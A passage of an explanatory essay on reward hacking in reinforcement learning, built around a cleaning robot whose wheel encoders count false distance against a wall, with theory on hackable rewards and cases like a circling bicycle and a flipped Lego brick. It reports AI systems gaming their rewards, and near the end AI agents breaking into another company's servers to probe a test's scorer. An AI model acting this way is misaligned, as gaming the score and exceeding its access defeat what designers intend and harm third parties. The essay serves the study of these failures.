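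In most of these cases, the reward described something close to what the researchers wanted, such as fast movement, but the policies earned it through motion that no real body could make. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count such cases as specification gaming because they include the training environment in the task specification and trace the fault to a false assumption about the simulator's physics. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it can lead a designer to rewrite the reward for forward motion, which would not correct the collision code.

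In a recent case, Marot and colleagues first modelled the skating robot's wheels as cylinders in the physics engine PhysX. When a skate tilted, the edges of the cylinders cut into the ground and the engine produced artificial impulses. The policy learned to use these to move the robot without effort, and earned high rewards. In a second simulator with differently shaped wheels, the same policy stayed upright for the full 60 s of every trial but hardly followed its speed commands. With commands between 1 and 2 m/s, its average error was 1.34 m/s. Replacing the cylinders with spheres during training removed the impulses. The resulting policy had an average error of 0.43 m/s in the second simulator and also made the real robot skate.

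A physics engine can also penalise correct behaviour. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines simulated tests in which a robot arm places objects in containers. In one episode, the arm put a can in a basket and let go. PhysX then reported an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single step. The can flew out, and the test recorded a failure. In the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the parts reported as overlapping were actually a median of 15 mm apart. They found that a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection caused the false contacts.

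On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained such an event. Some of the 40 would have failed anyway, since the success rate rose only from 83.1% to 87.3% when Zhou and colleagues replayed the affected episodes with a limit on how fast the engine separates bodies. The tests measured trained policies, but a learner training in the same simulator would sometimes place the can correctly and still lose its reward, and might learn to avoid the basket.

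Transfer to real robots more often fails without any exploit, because the policy depends on contact that differs slightly in reality. *PGDG* (2026) trained a two-armed robot in simulation to handle boxes, then ran 40 real trials of each of four tasks. The main cause of failure was the box slipping unexpectedly, which the study attributes mostly to simulation errors in friction and in how much the surfaces give way. The simulator treated cardboard as rigid, but the real boxes compressed and their edges rounded off, which reduced the effective friction. Policies trained on more physically realistic data still did better than the comparison policies on all four tasks.

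Slipping can also make a simulated robot travel too far. *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025) used a vehicle that turns by driving the wheels on its two sides at different speeds, which makes them skid. Given the same commands, the real vehicle travelled less far than the simulated one because the simulator left out some of the friction. If a designer rewarded the simulated cleaning robot for true displacement, a similar error could reward it for distance the real robot would not cover.

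Engineers can reduce such errors by measuring the real parts. For *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers dropped the robot's wheels onto a force plate, varying the weight and tyre pressure. They then tried many contact settings in the simulator and kept those that reproduced the measurements. A rough approximation of the wheel's shape worked better on the real robot than a perfect ring, even though the ring was closer to the true shape. They suspect that the rough shape made the policies more robust by adding noise to the contact.

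Another approach is to train on many versions of the physics. Mankowitz and colleagues train policies to do well in the worst case within a set of environments that the designer chooses. If the cleaning robot were trained this way with its encoder reward, pushing against the wall would get almost no reward on floors where the wheels stall. The policy with the best worst case would therefore be to drive, even though the reward is still wrong. If the designer included only slippery floors, that policy would be to push.

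The set must include the physical effect that matters. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found this with a real legged robot. Varying the inertia, control settings and moving friction of its joint motors during training gave poor results on the real machine. Performance became satisfactory only when training also varied static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome to start moving.

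### Stuck because the robot has not found the way out

A robot can get stuck even if the reward, sensors and physics are all correct and it does not plan with a model. Suppose the cleaning robot trains on the real floor with a reward for true displacement, and has learned in open space that driving forwards brings reward. At the wall, pushing brings no reward, but neither does turning until the robot has turned far enough to drive away, so the start of a turn looks no better than pushing.

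How long the robot stays there depends on how much its policy varies its actions. Suppose it issues ten commands a second, each turning command rotates it by 9°, and it must rotate 90° before it can drive along the wall. If it chooses forwards, left and right equally often, it needs 150 commands on average, or 15 seconds, to rotate that far. If it chooses forwards 99% of the time and splits the rest equally between left and right, the average rises to 10,000 commands, or about 17 minutes. That is longer than a ten-minute run, so the robot will often finish a run without any experience of leaving the wall.

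Zhong and colleagues saw something similar with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning method that does not plan with a model. They trained it for a million steps without obstacles, then let it continue learning among the walls. It failed all ten trials on each of six simulated tasks. They think it stayed in the traps because no single action brought the block or peg closer to the goal, and it was unlikely to find a sequence of actions that would do so within 500 steps. The failure can't be attributed to poor exploration alone, since the initial training had no walls.

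More random movement is not always enough to free a stuck robot. When Zhong and colleagues replaced their controller's recovery strategy with random actions, the controller still succeeded in 9 of 10 trials on one simulated peg task, where the robot could move away from the wall. On one of the block tasks, where the robot had to rotate the block against the wall in a long series of coordinated pushes, the number of successful trials fell from 8 to 1.

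### Comparing the stuck run with a good run

A designer who finds a robot stuck against the wall can test whether the reward is at fault. Someone drives the robot by hand to do the task well, and the designer scores that run and the stuck run with the same specified reward. If the stuck run scores higher, the reward is at fault and better learning will not help. If the good run scores higher, the robot has failed to find or carry out a higher-scoring policy, so the designer should look at its learning, sensors or model.

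The next table applies the test to ten-minute runs. For the simulator error, it assumes that the engine shakes the robot against the wall and that the reward counts this as 0.4 m of displacement per second.

| Situation | Stuck run | Good run |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder reward, wheels slip | 180 m | 150 m |
| True displacement, planning model lacks the wall | 3 m | 150 m |
| True displacement, poor exploration | 3 m | 150 m |
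| True displacement, simulator error, scored in the simulator | About 240 m | 150 m |
| The same policies, scored on a real floor | 3 m | 150 m |

The simulator rows show that the test can indicate a faulty reward when the reward is sound. If the runs come from a simulator, the designer should score both policies again on the real robot, or at least in a second simulator that handles contact differently. If the stuck policy scores higher than the other policy in one setting but lower in the other, its high score probably depends on an error in the simulated physics.

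Missing sensors can cause either run to earn more reward. If the reward is computed only from encoder readings, the stuck run earns more because the reward doesn't reflect the wall. If the reward uses the true position but the policy receives only encoder readings, the good run earns more. However, the person who drove the good run could see the room, and there may be no policy that does as well from encoder readings alone. To check this, the driver can repeat the run from another room, seeing only the robot's readings on a screen. If the driver also gets stuck, the robot probably needs another sensor.

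The test compares only two policies, so the reward can still be unsafe when the good run wins. For example, the encoder reward passes the test if it deducts 0.1 m for every second of contact, but a robot that drives in circles in the middle of the room still earns more than the good run.

A single pair of runs can also mislead when conditions vary. If the wheels slip on some floors and stall on others, more than about 83% of the floors must be slippery for always pushing to earn more reward on average than driving. A test on one wet floor would suggest that always pushing is best everywhere, while a test on one dry floor would not reveal the fault. The designer therefore has to score both policies over the same mixture of floors, starting positions and run lengths that the robot meets in training, with the same discount on later rewards.

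If the good policy still earns more reward and the robot plans with a model, the designer can compare the model's predictions with the robot's actual movement at the wall. For a robot that learns without a model, the designer can restart training from a policy that imitates the good run. If the robot then keeps driving, the original problem was probably poor exploration. If it drifts back to the wall, the designer should check whether its observations distinguish the wall from open floor and whether the learning algorithm works as intended.

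## Why a learner tends to find the unintended solution

A designer who scores both runs and sees the stuck one earn more knows that the reward is at fault. That alone does not explain how the robot got there, since a high-scoring policy does no harm if training never reaches it. The argument that training will reach it has four premises:

1. The reward depends on a measurement, not on the intended objective itself.
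2. In some condition the robot can reach, the measurement stays high while the objective fails.
3. Staying in that condition earns at least as much reward as the intended behaviour.
4. Training visits the condition often enough for the algorithm to reinforce the actions that lead to it.

If all four hold, the learner will tend to settle in that state. When the two behaviours earn exactly the same reward, chance events early in training may decide which one the robot learns.

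### The premises at the wall

Almost every physical robot has a reward that depends on a measurement, such as a camera's check for dirt or a mark given by a person who inspects the room afterwards. Whether a reward is safe therefore depends mostly on the other premises.

The robot must be able to cause the encoder error by its own actions. The encoder also counts false distance when somebody picks the robot up with its wheels running, but no motor command causes this, so there is little for training to reinforce. In a 3 m room, the robot can drive to a wall in at most ten seconds, but the encoder counts false distance there only if the wheels slip instead of stalling.

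On a slippery floor, pushing earns 180 m in ten minutes and driving back and forth earns 150 m. The robot gave up no reward to reach the faulty condition in that example, but it may have to give up a lot. Suppose the only wet patch is behind some chair legs, and the robot must spend a minute turning on the spot, earning nothing, to get there. In a five-minute run it would then collect 240 s × 0.3 m/s = 72 m, slightly less than the 75 m it gets from driving. In a ten-minute run it would collect 162 m, which is more than the 150 m from driving. The detour earns more than driving in any run longer than six minutes, so a reward that worked can fail when a designer lengthens the runs. If the learner discounts its rewards every second, the detour earns more in an endless run only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.997.

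In a small room, the robot will often reach the wall during training, but the benefit of staying there may be hard to detect. Each extra second of slipping earns 0.3 m, compared with an average of 0.25 m for driving back and forth. That adds 0.05 m to a total of 150 m, or about 0.03%. An algorithm that compares only the totals of whole runs would need a great many runs to distinguish this gain from random variation. An algorithm that heavily discounts later rewards gets a much clearer signal, because pushing earns 0.3 m in the next second, while turning earns nothing for two seconds.

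Small changes in the policy can have large effects. Suppose that ten times a second the robot at the wall either keeps pushing or begins a turn, which it always completes. If it keeps pushing with probability 0.9, it stays for about 0.9 s per visit and spends 7% of its time slipping. With a probability of 0.99 it stays for about 10 s and slips 45% of the time, and with 0.999 it stays for about 100 s and slips 89% of the time. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 changes fewer than one in a hundred of its commands at the wall but nearly doubles its time there. Training could therefore look harmless for most of its course and then go wrong quite suddenly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes earlier experiments in which the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

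### How a rare error takes over

A careful designer might check the encoder before training. Suppose a simple hand-written program drives the robot back and forth for 1,000 s, and the wheels slip briefly after some of its contacts with the wall, for a total of 20 s. The table compares this trial with an equally long run after training, when the robot has learned to stay at the wall.

| | Trial run | After training |
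|---|---|---|
| Time spent slipping | 20 s | 990 s |
| Encoder distance | 251 m | 300 m |
| True distance | 245 m | 3 m |
| False share of the encoder distance | About 2% | 99% |

In the trial, the encoder overstates the distance by about 2%, and all of that error comes from 20 s in which the reading is entirely wrong. The reading is right for the other 980 s. Most engineers would accept a 2% error, since worn tyres could cause one that size, but training changes how much time the robot spends in each condition and favours the conditions with the highest readings. The important figure is therefore the encoder's error in the worst condition the robot can reach, and the trial average gives almost no information about it.

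This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy metric stops being a good measure once it becomes a target for optimisation (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026).

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the law geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may also raise the true reward for a while. When the point hits a face, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

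The wall robot has a simple version of this geometry. Let d be the share of its time it spends driving and p the share it spends slipping. Every 10 s of driving needs 2 s of turning, so

1.2d + p ≤ 1

and any time left over is idle. The encoder reward is 0.3(d + p) metres per second, while the true speed is 0.3d. A robot that starts out idle can increase both shares, and then both quantities rise. If the shares grow equally, the idle time runs out when each is about 45%. Over ten minutes, such a robot has an encoder distance of 164 m and a true distance of 82 m. From there it can only exchange one activity for the other. Each second of driving it gives up frees 1.2 s for slipping, which adds 0.06 m to the count and takes 0.3 m off the true distance. Training that keeps raising the count ends at the wall, with 180 m on the encoder and almost no movement.

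The wall case may not be much more than an ordinary bug that testing would remove, since anyone who watches the trained robot for a minute will see the fault. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping groups, flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints. The remedies it gives, changing what the agent earns reward for or fixing the environment, are equally ordinary.

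A bug that affects 2% of an ordinary program's running time will usually stay at about 2%, whereas training can raise that to 99%. Tests before training are therefore weak evidence of how much a bug will matter, and tests after training apply only to the policy that training happened to find. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* notes that better optimisation often changes behaviour in unexpected ways. Its example is Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated runner. Researchers found a new cartwheeling movement for it that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

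Repairing one fault can also expose another. Once the designer deducts enough reward for contact, the robot that drives in circles earns 167 m, more than the one that crosses the room. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking is "not just a simple bug", because a score compresses many features of behaviour into one number and gives very different behaviours the same mark. The survey offers this as a hypothesis about AI models trained on human values, but it also describes the encoder, which gives the same reading for slipping and driving. Testing is still worthwhile if somebody watches what the robot does as well as checking its score.

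### Rewards that never mislead

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that can't mislead the learner at all. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* investigates whether such rewards exist. It calls two reward functions "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If π drives back and forth and π′ pushes against the wall, the encoder reward is 150 m for π and 180 m for π′, while true displacement is 150 m for π and 3 m for π′. One such pair of policies is enough to make the rewards hackable.

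Some pairs of rewards are trivially safe. A reward that is constant across policies never contradicts another. Two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, such as an encoder count in metres and the same count in centimetres, never contradict each other either. The paper calls such rewards equivalent. Its main theorem is that, if the environment has finitely many states and actions and the robot can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, every unhackable pair is either equivalent or includes a constant reward. The abstract mentions only the constant reward, so summaries that rely on it can wrongly suggest that even a change of units would make a reward unsafe.

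A constructed example shows why almost any difference between two rewards is enough to make the pair hackable. Suppose a repaired reward correctly gives its highest score to the best cleaning policy and its lowest to sitting idle. A third policy, which mostly drives over floor it has already cleaned, gets 80% of the best score but does 50% as much cleaning. Now consider a robot that makes a random choice at the start of each run, following the best policy with probability 65% and otherwise sitting idle. On average it gets 65% of the best score and does 65% as much cleaning. The reward ranks the third policy above this robot, but the robot cleans more, so the pair is hackable. Policies that make a fresh random choice at every step can't be mixed in quite this way, but the theorem holds for them too. Its proof relies on the return being a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each state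 and action.

The result still holds if the designer considers only policies whose return is close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, then for any reward there is a different, non-constant reward that never contradicts it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this holds only if the visit counts of the listed policies do not all lie on a straight line, a condition the original statement left out. They would lie on a line if the policies differed only in how they divided the robot's time between slipping and driving back and forth. Along that line a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so two rewards that both vary must either rank the policies identically or conflict.

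A safe reward exists for most finite lists of behaviours, but the designer's own reward may not be safe. If the list contains only sitting idle, driving back and forth, and driving in circles, the encoder count agrees with true displacement. Adding pushing against the wall to the list makes the two conflict.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument from wrong rewards to wrong physics. It calls two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, a planner whose model has no wall ranks driving on above turning round, but the real robot moves only if it turns. With a large set of policies, such reversals are essentially unavoidable for models that differ in how they rank policies. The conditions that guarantee a safe reward for a finite list of policies do not guarantee a safe model. However, the paper finds that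 a planner can keep reversals below a chosen size if it plans only a limited distance ahead.

These results show only that a reward could mislead a learner. Suppose drag on the slipping wheels limits the robot to 120 m of encoder distance at the wall. The pushing robot travels only 3 m, but the encoder reward still ranks it above a robot that drives for five minutes and then stops, which earns 75 m. The encoder reward and the true reward are therefore a hackable pair, yet the robot with the highest encoder reward is one that keeps moving across the floor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Its definition also counts behaviour that scores low on the proxy and high on the true reward, such as an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which a learner is unlikely to find. *A Definition of Catastrophic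 Performance* (2026) likewise notes that one cannot tell from a pair's hackability whether the trained policy will do well, badly or catastrophically.

### Policies that do not maximise reward

These comparisons rank policies by their return, but some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that a trained policy need not maximise reward. In their view, reward is only the signal an algorithm uses to adjust the policy. The trained policy keeps whatever behaviour was reinforced, and it need not represent reward or pursue it.

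Suppose the wall robot has a bumper and trains on a dry floor, where it learns to turn at every contact. If its designer then ends the training and moves it to a wet floor, it will keep turning at every contact, although pushing would now earn 20% more reward. Likewise, a robot that learned to push on a wet floor would stand against the wall on a dry one with its motors stalled, earning nothing. Both robots repeat what training reinforced, so neither maximises reward in its new room. Even if training continues on the wet floor, a robot that almost always turns may take a very long time to learn that pushing earns more.

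The 180 m alone does not imply that the robot will learn to push, so the argument also needs a premise about how often the robot reaches the wall during training. The argument does not require the robot to want reward or know that there is any, only an algorithm that makes actions more frequent when high counts follow them. Where the robot often slips during training, the objection changes how we should describe what it learned, but the robot still ends up pushing against the wall.

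The dispute matters more for systems that can reason about their own training. Some researchers argue that in such a system, a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward would usually outscore one that sticks to the task, so training would tend to select it. The wall example can't show whether current training methods produce such policies.

### Objectives with something left out

Other theoretical work studies rewards that accurately measure some of the things people value and leave out the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by attributes that a person wants more of, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing at once. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps increasing those.

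Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 18. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system may at first raise the total to 20, with all four attributes at 5. As it continues to optimise, it reduces diversity and well-being to the minimum, here assumed to be 0. Revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1.

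Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which the total eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns usually meet the first condition, since each further gain in revenue is then worth less than the diversity lost to achieve it.

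The wall robot fits this model poorly. The model assumes that the attributes in the robot's objective are things people value, and that the robot improves them in reality. Nobody values wheel rotation for its own sake, and the robot at the wall neither cleans nor covers any distance, so it isn't trading one for the other. It does use up time it could have spent cleaning, but the loss is limited because a neglected floor gets only as dirty as the household makes it. A better example would be a robot that actually covers more floor by driving faster but scratches the furniture.

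The same model partly supports the engineer who relies on testing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps updating the objective can get steady improvement, at least until the attributes matter about equally. For this to work, the person has to choose the attributes that matter most at each stage, and the robot must not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react.

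### Measurements that work only in the trial

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes false measurements more directly. Each state has a true reward, and a "corruption function" for that state turns it into the reward the agent observes. In most states the function changes nothing. The paper's example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. For the wall robot, the function would leave 0.3 m/s unchanged while the robot drives and turn 0 into 0.3 m/s while it slips.

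Unlike ordinary noise, an error of this kind doesn't average out over many runs. A thousand more runs at the wall would all give 180 m. Everitt and colleagues note that all their examples violate the seemingly reasonable assumption that the observed reward is never wrong by more than a small amount. The wall example also violates it, since the error there is as large as the highest reward the robot can earn.

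They also prove that a learner can't work out the true reward without some assumption about where the errors are. Any set of observed rewards is consistent with one world in which driving is good and the reading at the wall is false, and another in which the true values are reversed. The agent receives the same observations in both worlds, so it can't do well in both. Its greatest possible shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy. A person who sees the robot at the wall can tell that the reading is false because they know what cleaning is. The designer has to give the agent that knowledge, for example by specifying that readings from the middle of the room are reliable.

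Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why a designer would trust such a measurement. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that a "base policy" visits. A base policy is a known way of behaving, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it does this.

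The trial run can serve as the base policy. In its 1,000 s the robot drives for about 817 s, turns for 163 s and slips for 20 s. If the true reward is the robot's actual displacement, the encoder reward differs from it only during the 20 s of slipping. Ignoring discounting, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.93, so the encoder count is a good proxy by this definition. After training, the robot covers 3 m in the time the base policy covers 245 m, which makes the encoder reward hackable.

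One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests used a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward rose as total commuting time fell, and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under ordinary human driving. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,400. Four other tests, including insulin dosing and a robot that waters tomatoes, gave similar results.

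Their main theorem sets a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains over the base policy:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The symbols σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. If the base policy spends 2% of its time slipping and the new policy spends all of its time slipping, χ² is 1/0.02 − 1 = 49. The proxy gain is about 0.4 standard deviations, but the square-root term is about 2.5. The theorem therefore guarantees no improvement, and its limit is low enough to allow for a robot that does not move at all.

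A possible remedy, also based on the theorem, is to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy during training. With the penalty set according to the theorem, moving 1% of the robot's time from driving back and forth to slipping raises the proxy by 0.0005 m/s and the penalty by about 0.0029 m/s. The robot would therefore slip no more than it did in the trial. It would have no incentive to slip less either, because that would lower the count and also move it away from the base policy.

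In the traffic simulator, penalising differences in visited states raised the true reward to −1.15, compared with −0.93 for cars trained on the true reward itself. Penalising differences in actions is easier to implement and prevented the collapse in true reward, but it did not improve on the base policy in the insulin test or in a simulated epidemic. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that a small change in actions can lead to very different states, as when the wall robot's probability of pushing on rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

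The guarantee covers only policies that stay within states and actions the base policy also visited. If the designer had run the trial on a dry floor, where the wheels never slipped, the correlation would have been 1 and the formula would have set the penalty to zero. A designer who overlooked this limit would then have trained the robot on a wet floor with nothing to keep it from the wall.

Of these accounts, Laidlaw and colleagues' best fits the robot stuck against the wall. The trial made the encoder a sensible choice, but training then changed how often the robot was in the one condition where the encoder fails. The corruption function describes the false reading just as well, but it leaves out the trial that made the encoder look reliable. The definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* puts the encoder reward in the same class as far better rewards that misrank a single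 pair of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as the less strict of the two. The drawback of their definition is that calculating the correlation requires knowing the true reward during the trial, and the result depends on which trial is chosen.

### Knowing what the designer meant

A robot can learn to spin its wheels against a skirting board even if it is capable enough to understand that nobody wants this. Suppose the designer gives the wall robot a camera, a map and a language model that can explain what cleaning is for. The encoder still gives more reward for pushing than for driving. If training strengthens whatever actions earn more reward, the robot can know that slipping isn't cleaning and still learn to slip. Its understanding affects its behaviour only if something in its training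 or design makes it act on the designer's intention. The same knowledge could even help it earn the unintended reward, for instance by letting it recognise from across the room which stretch of floor is wet.

Earlier training can make an unintended solution less likely, because a system that has already learned to follow people's intentions may carry that habit into a new task. A robot that starts from random movements has no such habit. Understanding what the designer wants is not enough without the habit, and further training on a flawed reward could weaken it.

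Capable systems still pursue the score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that the problem grows with capability, and some experiments with simulated agents also suggest this. Understanding people's intentions would be more useful in a robot designed to treat its reward as uncertain evidence of what they want, because that understanding would then affect what the robot does.

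## Cases from real and simulated robots

Researchers have reported robots and simulated bodies exploiting faulty rewards since at least 1994. Most of the early cases were found by accident, when somebody trained a machine, saw it behave oddly and traced the behaviour to the reward. In newer experiments, researchers measure the specified reward and success at the task separately, so they can see the two diverge during training.

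### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to keep its balance and ride to a goal 1,000 m away. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and was not penalised for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point.

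Suppose the reward was one point for every metre of progress towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 m, the bicycle gets 60 m closer to the goal during one half of each lap and 60 m further away during the other, so it earns 60 points a lap and ends up where it began. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 m away earns 1,000 points once. After 17 laps the circling bicycle has 1,020 points, and it can keep earning more until the run ends.

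Circling earned reward, and the physics of a bicycle also made it easy. Randløv and Alstrøm point out that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain radius is very stable. An agent still learning to balance could settle into such a circle while collecting reward.

The simplest fix is to deduct as much for each metre lost as the agent earns for each metre gained, so that a full lap earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the general rule that shaping rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that the reward for a step is the change in some quantity that depends only on the state, such as the distance to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to its destination, but warned that such reward functions need great care.

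### A Lego robot that backed up

*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes a similar loop in a real robot, which was built from a Lego kit and ran the learning algorithm Sarsa on board. The robot was supposed to drive forwards along a marked path and follow its bends. It could go forward, left or right, and it earned reward for staying on the path. It learned to alternate two composite actions that moved it slowly backwards in a zigzag, which let it drive along the straight stretch at the start again and again without having to attempt a bend.

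A robot with no reverse command can still go backwards if its turns move it back a little, and the reward did not account for this. Suppose, for example, that "left" runs only the left wheel backwards and "right" only the right wheel. If the left wheel rolls back 4 cm and then the right wheel does the same, the robot ends up about 4 cm further back, facing the same way as before.

A reward for progress along the path would have removed the loop, but the robot's few sensors could not measure its position. The fix was to add a reward for choosing the forward action. That works on an open path, but a robot stuck against a wall would still receive the reward without moving, as it would with a reward for commanded speed.

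### Bodies that fell over

Some of Karl Sims's virtual creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics, and others exploited correct physics. In 1994, Sims scored creatures on reaching a target and expected them to walk or crawl there, but evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over towards it. A rigid body 2 m tall that topples about its base lands with its top 2 m away, without needing joints or a controller. The score did not account for the stored energy a tall body starts with, which it can turn into travel once. Sims fixed this by making taller creatures start further from the target.

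*AI Finds A Way* describes a simulated humanoid that went further by falling over first. A team led by Batra wanted to find as many different gaits as possible, and sorted them by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. Simulators for this task normally end a trial when the torso drops below a set height. When the team removed this rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and used its hips to push itself along, with its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground, which the team had assumed was impossible.

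The height rule exists to save computing time and make learning more stable, but it had also unintentionally kept the humanoid on its feet. Batra's team was looking for unusual gaits, so the result did no harm. A designer who wanted a walking robot and removed the same rule to simplify the program might not notice that the rule had enforced part of the task.

### The wrong point on a brick

In a 2017 DeepMind experiment by Popov and colleagues, a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the arm earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face while it was not touching the brick. The arm flipped the red brick over and left it on the table.

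Suppose, for illustration, that each brick has a body 2 cm high with 0.4 cm studs on top. The bottom face of the red brick is at a height of 0 when the brick stands upright on the table, and at 2 cm when the arm has pressed it onto the blue brick. If the red brick lies upside down on the table, it rests on its studs and the same face is at 2.4 cm. With these dimensions, flipping the brick would score higher than stacking it, and it takes much less skill than grasping, lifting, aligning and releasing.

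The designers had implicitly assumed that the brick would stay the right way up. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. The original paper gives a slightly different account, in which the arm's reward for grasping used the wrong reference point on the brick.

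A similar assumption caused a problem in 2018, when a bug in Gym, OpenAI's collection of training environments, allowed a robot that was supposed to move a block on a table to move the table instead. A reward based on the block's position in the room is the same whether the robot gets the block there by moving the block or the table. Fixing the table to the floor, or measuring the block's position relative to the table, would prevent this.

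### Robots that learned to reverse

Readers can reproduce a case from *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training simulated robots. A small wheeled robot called a Jetbot receives a direction as its command and should drive that way at full speed. The reward uses the robot's forward speed, v, which is negative when it reverses, and its alignment, a, which is 1 when it faces the commanded direction and −1 when it faces the opposite way.

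The tutorial tries three formulas in turn. The table gives the reward under each, assuming a top speed of 0.3 m/s.

| Behaviour | v + a | v × a | v × eᵃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving forwards in the commanded direction | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Facing the commanded direction, not moving | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing in the commanded direction | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.11 |
| Driving forwards in the opposite direction | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.11 |

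When the reward terms are added, a Jetbot that turns to face the commanded direction and stops earns 1 out of a possible 1.3. It would earn the same while pushing against a wall in that direction. Isaac Lab compares adding the terms to a logical OR, because the robot can earn reward for either one, and multiplying them to a logical AND.

When the reward was the product of the two terms, the Jetbots trained faster but learned to drive in reverse whenever the command pointed behind them, because both terms were then negative and their product was positive. The formula does not account for a wheeled robot's ability to drive backwards, and reversing also saves the time needed to turn round.

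The third formula replaces the alignment with its exponential, which is always positive, so reversing always lowers the reward. The Jetbots trained on it turned round and drove forwards. A robot driving forwards in exactly the wrong direction still receives a reward of 0.11 m/s, but the reward is over seven times as large once it has turned round, so turning is the better policy in all but the shortest runs.

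According to Isaac Lab, reversing may be acceptable. Whether it counts as a failure depends on a decision the designer had not yet made, such as whether the robot would carry a camera that points only forwards.

In a much-repeated story, the owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum made by iRobot, rewards it for speed and penalises it for hitting things with its bumper. The Roomba learns to drive backwards because it has no bumper at the back. The story usually comes without a reward formula, a training time or a number of runs, so it should be treated as an anecdote.

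The behaviour is physically plausible. If the wall robot's reward counted wheel rotation in either direction, it could back into the wall to avoid a deduction for pressing its front bumper.

The builder of a small hobby car published the details of a related case. The car learned to steer through a real apartment using camera images. It received a penalty when an accelerometer detected a collision, and nothing otherwise. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which avoids collisions indefinitely in an open space. The builder added a penalty that kept growing unless the car drove straight, and the car then learned to get round some of the obstacles, though not ones it had never seen. After every collision, an automatic routine backed the car away and turned it round, so it could not have learned to stay against a wall, whatever the reward.

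### More capable learners and planted faults

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether a better learner is more likely to exploit a faulty reward, which accidental cases don't show. They trained agents of different abilities on rewards that they had deliberately made wrong. The agents controlled autonomous cars in traffic, managed an epidemic, dosed insulin and played an Atari video game, all in simulation.

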